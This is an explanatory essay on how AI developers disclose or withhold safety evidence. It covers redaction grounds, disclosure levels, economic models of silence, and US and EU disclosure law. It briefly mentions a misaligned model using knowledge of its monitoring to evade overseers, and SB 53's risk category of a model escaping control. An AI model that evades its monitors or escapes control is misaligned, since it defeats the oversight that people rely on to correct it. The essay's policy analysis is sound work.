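# Disclosing sealed or proprietary safety evidence: what the public can be told when the data cannot be shared

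## What counts as sealed safety evidence, and why is it withheld?

Safety evidence is the test results, accident investigations, failure records and expert analysis that people use to judge whether a technology is safe enough to build, sell or keep in service. Sealed safety evidence is the part that informed a decision but that somebody withholds from the public, with or without giving a reason. Drug makers, air-accident investigators, nuclear regulators and courts have handled such evidence for decades. The problem has become more serious with frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Some of the most important tests of these models measure whether they can help someone break into computers or build a biological weapon, and a full account of such a test could itself help someone do these things.

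A test that nobody ran does not count as sealed evidence, because there are no results to withhold. But a reader who finds no mention of a test cannot tell whether nobody ran it or the company is withholding the results.

### The documents in which the evidence appears

An AI developer's main public account of a model is usually its system card, which is released with the model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report is broader, weighing capabilities, threats and safeguards together to reach an overall level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary set of rules, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under this policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, separately from its system cards. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's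 staff write the report and its chief executive approves it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in which each claim rests on sub-claims or evidence. Nuclear regulators audit the assumptions behind such cases. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls for safety cases for AI because the claim to be supported is that something will not happen, and a high average score is weak evidence for that. When evidence is sealed, a safety case also lets readers see which claim rests on the withheld item and which other claims depend on it.

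In an outside review, a person or body with some independence from the developer sees sealed evidence and reports on it publicly. Reuters described one such arrangement in October 2026, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk teams, but could not see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly object to the redactions.

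### Three grounds for withholding

Safety evidence is usually sealed to protect national security or commercial confidentiality, or because the information itself is dangerous. Anthropic gives all three as reasons for redacting a risk report, along with personal privacy, and does not present the list as complete.

National security has the most formal rules. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets them out. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they have authorized may classify information, and only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A private company therefore cannot classify its own test results, but the government can classify results from tests that it ran or commissioned. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that release would do to the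 country. That official, a successor, a supervisor or someone with delegated authority can declassify the information, but a company that took part in the test cannot. Officials must also set a date or event for declassification, ten years away by default and at most 25, and nothing may stay classified indefinitely. The exceptions to those time limits cover the identity of human informants and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Ten years is a very long time for an AI model, which its maker may replace within months.

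A company imposes commercial confidentiality itself and can lift it whenever it likes. It binds outsiders by contract. For *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters saw an agreement that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Release would mainly harm the company by helping its rivals. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that the share of computing power a company devotes to internal work can reveal its research strategy, and that an internal model's family can reveal a new training run well before release. Much of this information soon stops being sensitive. The same paper suggests giving model-family details to auditors and regulators first and to everyone else after a short delay. But trade secrets, unlike classified files, have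 no date on which they must be released.

Charnock and colleagues also listed a different kind of worry, that news of models working with little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. This worry is natural for a company, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, because the information's relevance to safety is what would make its release harmful to the company.

Anyone holding safety evidence, whether a developer, a university group or an evaluator, can withhold it on the ground that the information itself is dangerous. The harm would fall on strangers if someone misused it. There is generally no equivalent of the classifying official to make this decision, and Navaie feared that without a procedure the exception would become a cover for "selective opacity". He proposes a named committee with outside members, which would record who could misuse the material and how, how much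 harm is plausible, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, how much to release, and when to review the decision. A public log would show that the restriction exists, and anyone could contest it before a new committee. How long the danger lasts depends on the material. A software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the fix, but a workable weapon design stays dangerous, which is presumably why the classification order exempts such designs from its time limits.

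The reasons for withholding safety evidence often overlap, as they do for the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how a developer might show evaluators anything from a bare list of safeguards to the filters' thresholds and internal weights, and warns that the fuller version could help attackers if it leaked. Those details are also proprietary. A company willing to give up the trade secret would still have to consider the security risk, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason led a company to withhold the details.

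The stated reason for withholding evidence can also hide another motive. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, three of them civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued, and the Air Force refused to produce its accident report, even to the trial judge, swearing that release would hamper national security and the development of secret equipment. The Supreme Court sided with the government on the privilege in 1953, and the widows settled for 75% of their original award. A daughter of one engineer obtained the declassified papers in 2000. *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005), by the press-freedom group RCFP, reported that they described negligence by the base commander, mechanics and crew, and mentioned the secret electronics without detail. On that reading, the national security claim had protected the government from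 the kind of liability that any private firm would like to avoid.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit held that the Air Force's secrecy claim could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the B-29, which was enough to defeat the families' charge of fraud on the court. Because the test for fraud was very demanding, the ruling does not establish that secrecy was necessary. Even with the whole report in front of them, the judges remarked that nobody could now say with certainty which details would have interested a Soviet spy, which shows how hard it is to settle the motive for withholding it. US rules have since forbidden officials to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders who cannot see a file would struggle to notice a breach.

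### Levels of disclosure

Suppose a company announces that its new model failed a test of dangerous cyber capability. Failure is reassuring here because it means the model lacked that capability. The test had 50 tasks, each a simulated computer network to break into. The company had decided beforehand that 20 successes would count as dangerous, and the model succeeded at six. The company keeps the tasks and the transcripts of the model's attempts secret because they contain working attack techniques and because future models could train on the tasks, which would spoil the test.

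The company can still choose to disclose that the evidence exists, what it is about, how testers gathered it, what they concluded, or the data itself.

| Level | What the company could publish | What a reader would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It ran a test before release that it will not describe | Which risk the test concerned |
| Subject | The test, run in a given month, concerned breaking into networks | Whether the test was any good, and how the model did |
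| Method | There were 50 tasks and a danger line of 20; who wrote the tasks, which tools and how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on | The result |
| Conclusion | The model solved six tasks, and the company judges it to be below the danger line | Any means of checking the count or the difficulty of the tasks |
| Data | The tasks, every transcript and the score on each | Very little, but attackers would have it all too |

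Each row of the table assumes that the company has also published the rows above it, but in practice companies choose which rows to publish. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, examined OpenAI's biology tests of its o3 model. OpenAI published results from four tests, and the model matched or clearly beat human experts on most of them. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats but had not crossed its threshold for high risk. It did not explain how it reached that conclusion from the results, or which results would have changed it.

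Companies fairly often disclose only that withheld evidence exists. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one entry only as "Appendix redacted", with a page number. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company blacked out an entire incident in a later report, although its own model, Claude, judged the incident to be among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, which would have told readers at least what the incident was about.

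Disclosing only the subject of an assessment can mislead people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers agreements under which the public learns only the purpose and dates of an outside assessment, and warns that people may take participation alone as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate. For example, "We tested the model for cyber danger" sounds like good news but contains no result. The paper also describes a published summary that discloses both method and conclusion. It gives the scope, the evaluators' access, the main findings, the limitations and the recommendations, but not the detailed supporting evidence.

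Companies can disclose their conclusions in more or less detail. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, set as a minimum that companies disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold fixed in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3. It also asked them to consider publishing raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1. The difference matters in the cyber case because "below 20" would also be true of a model that solved 19 tasks, which readers would view differently.

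### Audiences

Citizens, regulators, outside reviewers, competitors and attackers can all read a public document, so most schemes for handling sealed evidence try to give some of these groups more information than others. Navaie's scheme gives researchers four options: publish in full, publish with redactions, share the material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms, or announce the restriction now and release the material once the risk has fallen. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level or redacted summaries and send the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. They also warn against disclosure to misaligned AI models, since a model with information about how it is monitored may be better able to evade its overseers.

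Regulators can receive material that would be reckless to publish. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, lists indicators of insider threats as material for confidential submission, not for a public summary. Developers' own promises to share information with governments can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks because its wording was so loose. The company said it would "aim to" tell government authorities about a model posing an unmitigated risk to public safety, and that it "may" include test designs and results.

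Developers may also give one government access to a model and not another. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted its Astra model for review in the United States. The same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that the public cannot see and tell the public what they found, but they could also leak it. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that staff of evaluation firms might take proprietary information to rivals, and the parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), addressed to a leading AI research conference, proposes that evidence too restricted even for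 confidential review should not support a claim that a model is "below threshold". The company in the cyber example makes that claim, so under the proposal it would have to open the tasks and transcripts to a confidential panel or approved auditors.

### Why tell the public at all?

Publication might seem unnecessary if a competent regulator sees everything. Drug companies, as Navaie noted, do not publish how they synthesise their products, and few patients mind. Publishing a transcript of a simulated break-in could help attackers, who read public documents closely, but most citizens could do little with it. Governments may also benefit from secrecy. A Semafor columnist argued in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that seeing new models early could help the United States in cyber attack and defence, and that one would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.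 Developers may also admit reviewers more readily if little is published. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted a report on one such incident at OpenAI.

The first reason to tell the public is that the regulator has limited power to act. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up American testing of frontier models but states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. An official who learned in confidence that a model was dangerous could not use that order to block its release. Confidential channels can also narrow without outsiders noticing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*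 (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported instruction to the government's own evaluators to stop publishing on what leading models can do. The testing framework is also secret, so neither the companies nor the government have to disclose who took part, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

People outside government also have decisions to make. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argued that when something goes wrong, businesses that build on these models need to know whether the cause was their own set-up or a flaw that testers missed. It added that secret criteria invite the suspicion that a company passed through political favour. Charnock and colleagues made a more modest and probably more durable argument that a public statement creates a record against which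 others can check the company's later claims and actions.

Most objections to publication are about publishing data. The commentary accepted that details useful for a cyber attack should stay secret, but objected to the withholding of definitions and criteria. The Semafor columnist, though patient with the government, granted that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to disclose methods. For the company with the cyber test, listing the tools the model had and the kinds of network it attacked would help readers judge whether six out of 50 is reassuring, but might also give an attacker some idea of what to try.

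## How much should a claim count when its evidence is withheld?

An assurance is informative only to the extent that the speaker would not have given it if the evidence were bad. If the company with the cyber test would have called its model safe whatever the score, a reader who cannot see the transcripts learns nothing from the statement. Readers can calculate how much an assurance should count using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

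### What an assurance is worth

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that the company would make a favourable statement about a safe model 95% of the time and about a dangerous one 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, it would make favourable statements about 855 of the 900 safe ones and 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. So 60 of its 915 favourable statements, or about 6.6%, would concern dangerous models. A favourable statement therefore cuts the reader's estimate of the risk by only about a third, from 10% to 6.6%.

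A strict reviewer who would make favourable statements about only 10% of dangerous models is much more reliable. Ten of that reviewer's 865 favourable statements would be wrong, or about 1.2%.

| Chance of a favourable statement if the model is dangerous | Risk after a favourable statement | Risk if no favourable statement comes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 45% | 5% | 55% |
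| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

The stricter the speaker, the more a reader should worry when the favourable statement fails to appear.

Even a company that truthfully reports every result will reach the same 60% if its test catches only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts. Even an honest reviewer would not fix this weakness by merely checking the company's count against the transcripts. For the same reason, two assurances are often worth less than they seem. Favourable statements from both the company and the strict reviewer would bring the risk down to about 0.7% if they made their mistakes independently, but the second statement would add much less if both relied on the same 50 tasks.

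Suppose readers reason perfectly and will accept a model if they think the risk is no higher than 5%. The row for 45% shows that a company that knows this, and chooses how hard its own test is, can use a test that passes 45% of dangerous models and still win their acceptance.

Readers cannot look up the 60% figure for a real company, so they have to estimate it. It helps to know whether the company has published unfavourable results before, whether it set its danger threshold before running the test, and what it would lose if a false statement came to light. The evidence from OpenAI's biology tests of o3 is mixed. The company did publish worrying scores, but readers don't know what would have changed its conclusion, so they cannot tell how often it would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

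### Why silence can be bad news

A company can also say nothing, but in 1981 two economists separately showed that, under certain conditions, others can infer almost everything it is withholding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could profit by keeping quiet about poor quality. He imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and the seller may be vague but cannot lie. If a box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". Similarly, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

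Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, works through the argument with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0:

1. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, and employers will assume that figure for anyone who is silent.
2. Every silent student with more than 2.9 now does better by speaking up. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45.
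3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 speak up in turn, which lowers the average again. This continues until only students with the lowest possible grade have nothing to gain by revealing it.

Economists call this process unravelling. It cannot stop halfway, because if employers assumed that students who stayed silent had, say, a 2.3, everyone above 2.3 would reveal their grades, and those who stayed silent would average less than 2.3.

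By this argument, if everyone knew that the company had run the cyber test and could prove its score without giving anything up, readers should take silence about the score to mean that the model solved all 50 tasks. They should take "below 20" to mean that it solved 19.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything concealed is unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom conceded that this requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a reader of a system card cannot do.

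Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. This version resembles a system card more closely, since few people could absorb every test a developer runs. A reader who sees ten good results chosen from a hundred should assume the other ninety are no better than the worst of the ten.

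If unravelling worked everywhere, a law against false statements with serious penalties would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. But Grossman assumes that sellers cannot lie, that disclosure and checking cost nothing, and that buyers reason correctly about the seller's motives. Disclosing sealed safety evidence usually does have a cost, because it would help rivals or attackers.

### When disclosure is costly

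Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. In the simplified form that Smith teaches, disclosure has a fixed cost c, so a party discloses only if the quality of its evidence, minus c, exceeds the value readers assign to undisclosed evidence.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible evidence of safety, and disclosing evidence lowers a party's payoff by c. If everyone below some threshold T stays silent, the silent parties average T/2, so readers value each of them at T/2. A party exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If c is 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent and readers value each of them at 0.1. If c reaches 0.5, even parties with excellent evidence stay silent, and readers learn nothing from silence.

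Silence is therefore ambiguous, unlike in the case of the apples. As Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's model, traders cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or has good news that it has decided not to release. A large disclosure cost, c, makes the ambiguity worse. A developer that says publication would reveal its research strategy is in effect claiming that c is high.

Companies may prefer a rule that none of them disclose. Smith points out that disclosure does not change what investors believe on average, since good news about one firm makes them think worse of the silent ones. A firm that has not yet seen its results would therefore rather commit to never disclosing and avoid the cost of disclosure. If its results were good, it would then want to break that commitment. The public may be better off if it does, because details that are costly for the company to reveal can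 be useful to everyone else.

Whether the cost of disclosing keeps companies silent also depends on how well readers understand what companies publish. In Verrecchia's version with evenly spread quality, any cost keeps some companies silent. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that when readers take in disclosures imperfectly, every company still discloses if the cost is small enough. Such readers partly mistake a poor result for a better one, so even the company with the worst evidence gains something by publishing. This finding is not entirely reassuring, because the extra disclosure depends on readers' mistakes.

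### When some parties cannot disclose

Sometimes a party has no evidence it can show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about matters such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price without harming the business. He argued that managers can stay quiet because outsiders do not know whether they have the information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Smith notes that the same reasoning covers a manager who has the information but cannot credibly convey it. A company is in that position if the government has classified its test results.

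The effect is easy to calculate. Let quality again run evenly from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that a party can show its evidence. Those who can will stay silent if their quality is below a threshold T. Two groups are then silent:

- a share 1 − q who cannot show anything, with an average quality of 1/2;
- a share q × T who could disclose but prefer not to, with an average quality of T/2.

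Readers cannot tell the groups apart, so they value silence at the average of both. A party exactly at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, which means that

T = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × T × T/2] / [(1 − q) + q × T].

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0. If s stands for √(1 − q), the positive solution is

T = s / (1 + s).

The threshold is about 0.41 when half of all parties can show their evidence (q = 0.5) and about 0.24 when nine in ten can (q = 0.9). It falls to zero as q approaches 1, which matches Grossman's result.

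By the same algebra, s is both the share of all parties that stay silent and the share of silent parties that have a real reason to. At q = 0.5, about 71% of parties are silent, and 71% of those have a real reason. At q = 0.9, only 32% are silent, but about two-thirds of them are hiding something.

A party with the worst possible evidence gains the most from this. At q = 0.5, readers treat it as if its quality were 0.41. The parties that really cannot disclose lose, because their average quality is 0.5 and readers value them at 0.41 too. A reader who assumed the worst, as in Grossman's apple example, would treat them even more unfairly.

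*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes an example close to safety testing, in which a product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, while one with a bad result stays silent and passes for a seller whose test was inconclusive. An AI company could do the same, since a safety test can also be inconclusive, for instance if the software that runs it breaks down. The problem is not specific to Dye's set-up. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several models with different kinds of evidence and finds that unravelling fails in all of them when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it lacks any.

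Later events can reveal that a party was withholding information. Jung and Kwon consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. The news makes investors more pessimistic about a company that stays silent, so a manager who has been withholding mediocre information may release it to show that matters are not as bad as investors fear. The release also reveals that the manager had withheld it. If an AI company answers a public scandal with a reassuring test result from months earlier, readers can reasonably ask why it did not publish the result then.

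Which explanation fits better, Verrecchia's or Dye's, depends on what outsiders know. Smith suggests that Verrecchia's, which is based on costs, is likelier when a firm clearly has the information, as when it redacts a contract it must file with regulators. Dye's suits drug trials, where outsiders may not know whether a result has arrived. Both situations occur in frontier AI. Anthropic's policy commits it to regular risk reports, so readers know it has assessed its models' risks, but they usually do not know whether a company has run a particular unscheduled test.

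### Checking the reasons for silence

In Dye's model, parties with bad evidence can conceal it by staying silent only because other parties have a real reason for silence. If someone checks those reasons, the public can therefore learn more from a party's silence without seeing any of the evidence.

Suppose half of all parties cannot disclose, and a trusted checker can confirm the reason for four-fifths of those that cannot. Out of 100 parties, 40 are confirmed, leaving 50 that can disclose and 10 that cannot and have no way to prove it. Among these 60, q is about 0.83, and the threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.29, so more of the parties with poor evidence find it worthwhile to disclose. The 40 confirmed parties also gain, because readers value them at 0.5 and no longer confuse them with the rest. Honest companies therefore have a reason to want the check. The committee that Navaie proposed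 for dangerous information could carry it out.

A check should cover exactly what the company is withholding. In the cyber example, the company has a good reason to seal its transcripts, which contain working attacks, but that reason does not extend to the bare score of six out of 50. If the company withheld the score too, readers would be right to respond with something close to Milgrom's skepticism, provided they knew the company could have proved the score without releasing the transcripts, for example by having an outside reviewer confirm it.

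Confirming that a company has a valid reason to withhold evidence at best returns readers to the estimate they held before the silence, and it may leave them with a worse one. Dye's calculation treats parties that cannot disclose as average, and Zhu notes that the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model is also independent of what the information shows. This assumption often fails when the information is dangerous. A model's transcripts contain a successful break-in for each task it solved, so a model that solved 40 tasks leaves more dangerous material than one that solved six. The company with the more dangerous model therefore has the stronger case for secrecy, and a checker who confirms that the transcripts are too dangerous to publish also gives readers some evidence that the model is dangerous.

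### Statements that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that sellers don't lie. Grossman argued that an honest seller would guarantee any claim buyers could easily check, so buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. He gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague. "Our model is safe" is also too vague to verify. "Our model solved six of 50 tasks" is precise enough, but only someone with access to the transcripts can check it.

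On Grossman's strict view, a company's assurance about sealed evidence would count for nothing unless the company faced a penalty for lying. The Bayesian calculation gives some weight to an assurance from any company that would sometimes hold back a favourable statement about a dangerous model.

Grossman proposed another way to make a claim credible when quality is too hard to verify. A carmaker can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and a buyer should suspect a maker who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for certain harms. This would work tolerably for frequent, moderate losses traceable to the model, but badly for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

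### How people read silence

The models also assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, with senders withholding more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious.

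Such readers can give a party reason to withhold evidence even when it faces no cost or obstacle to publishing. Suppose again that everyone knows the party has the evidence and can publish it freely, and that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If half the readers take silence to mean average quality, the other half reason correctly, and the party cares about the average of their opinions, it will stay silent whenever its quality is below one-third.

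The finding about feedback is discouraging for sealed evidence, because readers seldom learn what was withheld. The families of the engineers killed in the B-29 crash waited about half a century to find out. The laboratory game may exaggerate the problem for regulators and specialist journalists, who read company documents for a living and can compare companies. It probably describes the general public better. The participants also had an easier task than readers of sealed safety evidence, who must judge both what the silence implies and whether the stated reason for it is genuine.

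Companies sometimes disclose more than the theory predicts. Smith reports that managers often disclose bad news, and cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma finding that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often they do. In those models, managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear being sued for withholding bad news. Grossman deliberately left out any lasting relationship between seller and buyer, to make conditions as favourable to concealment as possible. But AI developers release new models to the same public every few months, so they can benefit from candour. When a developer publishes an embarrassing result, a sensible reader will think it less likely to vouch for a dangerous model, and will give more weight to its next favourable statement.

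### More than one kind of good news

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which evidence is good. The products in Grossman's model can have many characteristics, but the buyers are identical, so they all rank the products in the same order. AI companies address audiences that disagree. A high score on the cyber test worries the public, while an investor may see it as a sign that the model is very capable, and a rival may take it as proof that a line of research works.

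Economists have studied a similar conflict in firms that want to impress investors without attracting competitors. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which good news about a market raises the firm's share price but may tempt a rival to enter. The firm discloses the news if the rival will probably enter anyway, because it has little to lose, but may withhold even good news if the rival's decision depends on it. In a model by Wagenhofer from the same year, some firms disclose only middling results and withhold the best and worst.

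Readers therefore have less reason to infer danger when a company withholds a result. The company with the cyber test might withhold its score because the model is alarmingly good at breaking into networks, or because a score of six out of 50 would disappoint customers who want to use the model to test their own defences.

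## What must AI companies publish, and what may they keep back?

Readers can learn more from a company's silence when they know the law required disclosure. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first American law to require frontier AI companies to publish safety documents. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which the think tank AEI compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The idea behind SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The statute is much more specific about what companies must disclose than about how government bodies should check it.

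### What California requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model might cross them, how it uses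 outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The law lets companies set their own thresholds. The company in the cyber example would have to explain how it chooses a threshold, but it could have set this one at 40 successes instead of 20.

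A developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. Much of the required content is basic, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Because these are only summaries, SB 53 never requires a company to publish its data. The company with the cyber test could withhold its tasks and transcripts without special permission. It could probably also leave out the score of six and report only that the model fell below the danger line, since the law does not say how detailed a summary must be.

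### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The permitted reasons do not include avoiding embarrassment, the worry about regulatory scrutiny that Charnock and colleagues recorded, or the confidentiality of commercial information that is not a trade secret. But companies can read "trade secret" broadly. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes a challenge to a different California law, in which Elon Musk's xAI argued that its training datasets are trade secrets because their value depends on their not being public.

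A company that redacts information must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document. For instance, it might write that it removed two paragraphs on attack techniques because they would help attackers. The company must describe the redaction only as far as the concern behind it allows, so it can omit the description if it thinks that would be dangerous too. The company must keep the unredacted information for five years.

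These rules apply only to passages that a company writes into a document and then removes. If a company leaves a worrying test out of its summary, it doesn't have to describe the omission or, under this provision, keep the information. That gives companies an incentive to write thin summaries, which look cleaner than full ones with visible redactions.

The main protection against a misleading summary is a ban on false statements. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly and reasonably relied on a weak test would therefore escape liability, so the bans do little about honest errors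 that can make an assurance unreliable.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, but the fine alone gives readers only a modest reason to trust an assurance they would otherwise doubt.

### What only the state receives

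Companies often use their most capable models internally for some time before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists have no right to see them. The legislature said it exempted these documents because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise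 the response to an incident.

Starting in January 2027, the Office must instead produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It goes to the legislature and the governor, and SB 53 does not expressly require anyone to publish it. The report does not have to cover the summaries of internal risk, so the public may learn nothing from them. Few companies are large enough to fall under the law, so the Office may also struggle to say anything useful about an incident without revealing which company was involved.

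### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The first version included stronger checks than California's law. According to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies would have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit, with appropriate redactions.

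In March 2026 New York repealed that text and replaced it with an article modelled on California's SB 53. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027, and none of its ten section headings mentions an audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Like California, New York allows redactions but requires developers to describe and justify them.

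The two states differ more in how they enforce these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules. It could presumably use those powers to define a proper justification for a redaction. California considered giving its attorney general rulemaking power but left this out of the final bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's fines also rise from up to $1 million for a first violation to up to $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

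The European Union gives its regulator more information than either state does. Its AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary code finished in 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter give a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it.

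The public, however, may get less than in California. Companies that have signed the code publish only summaries of the two documents, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, a broader category than trade secrets. EU officials can compare the summary with the full document, which California officials do not routinely do. But the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential material, so an official who found the summary inadequate could not simply publish the rest.

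### Enforcement by late 2026

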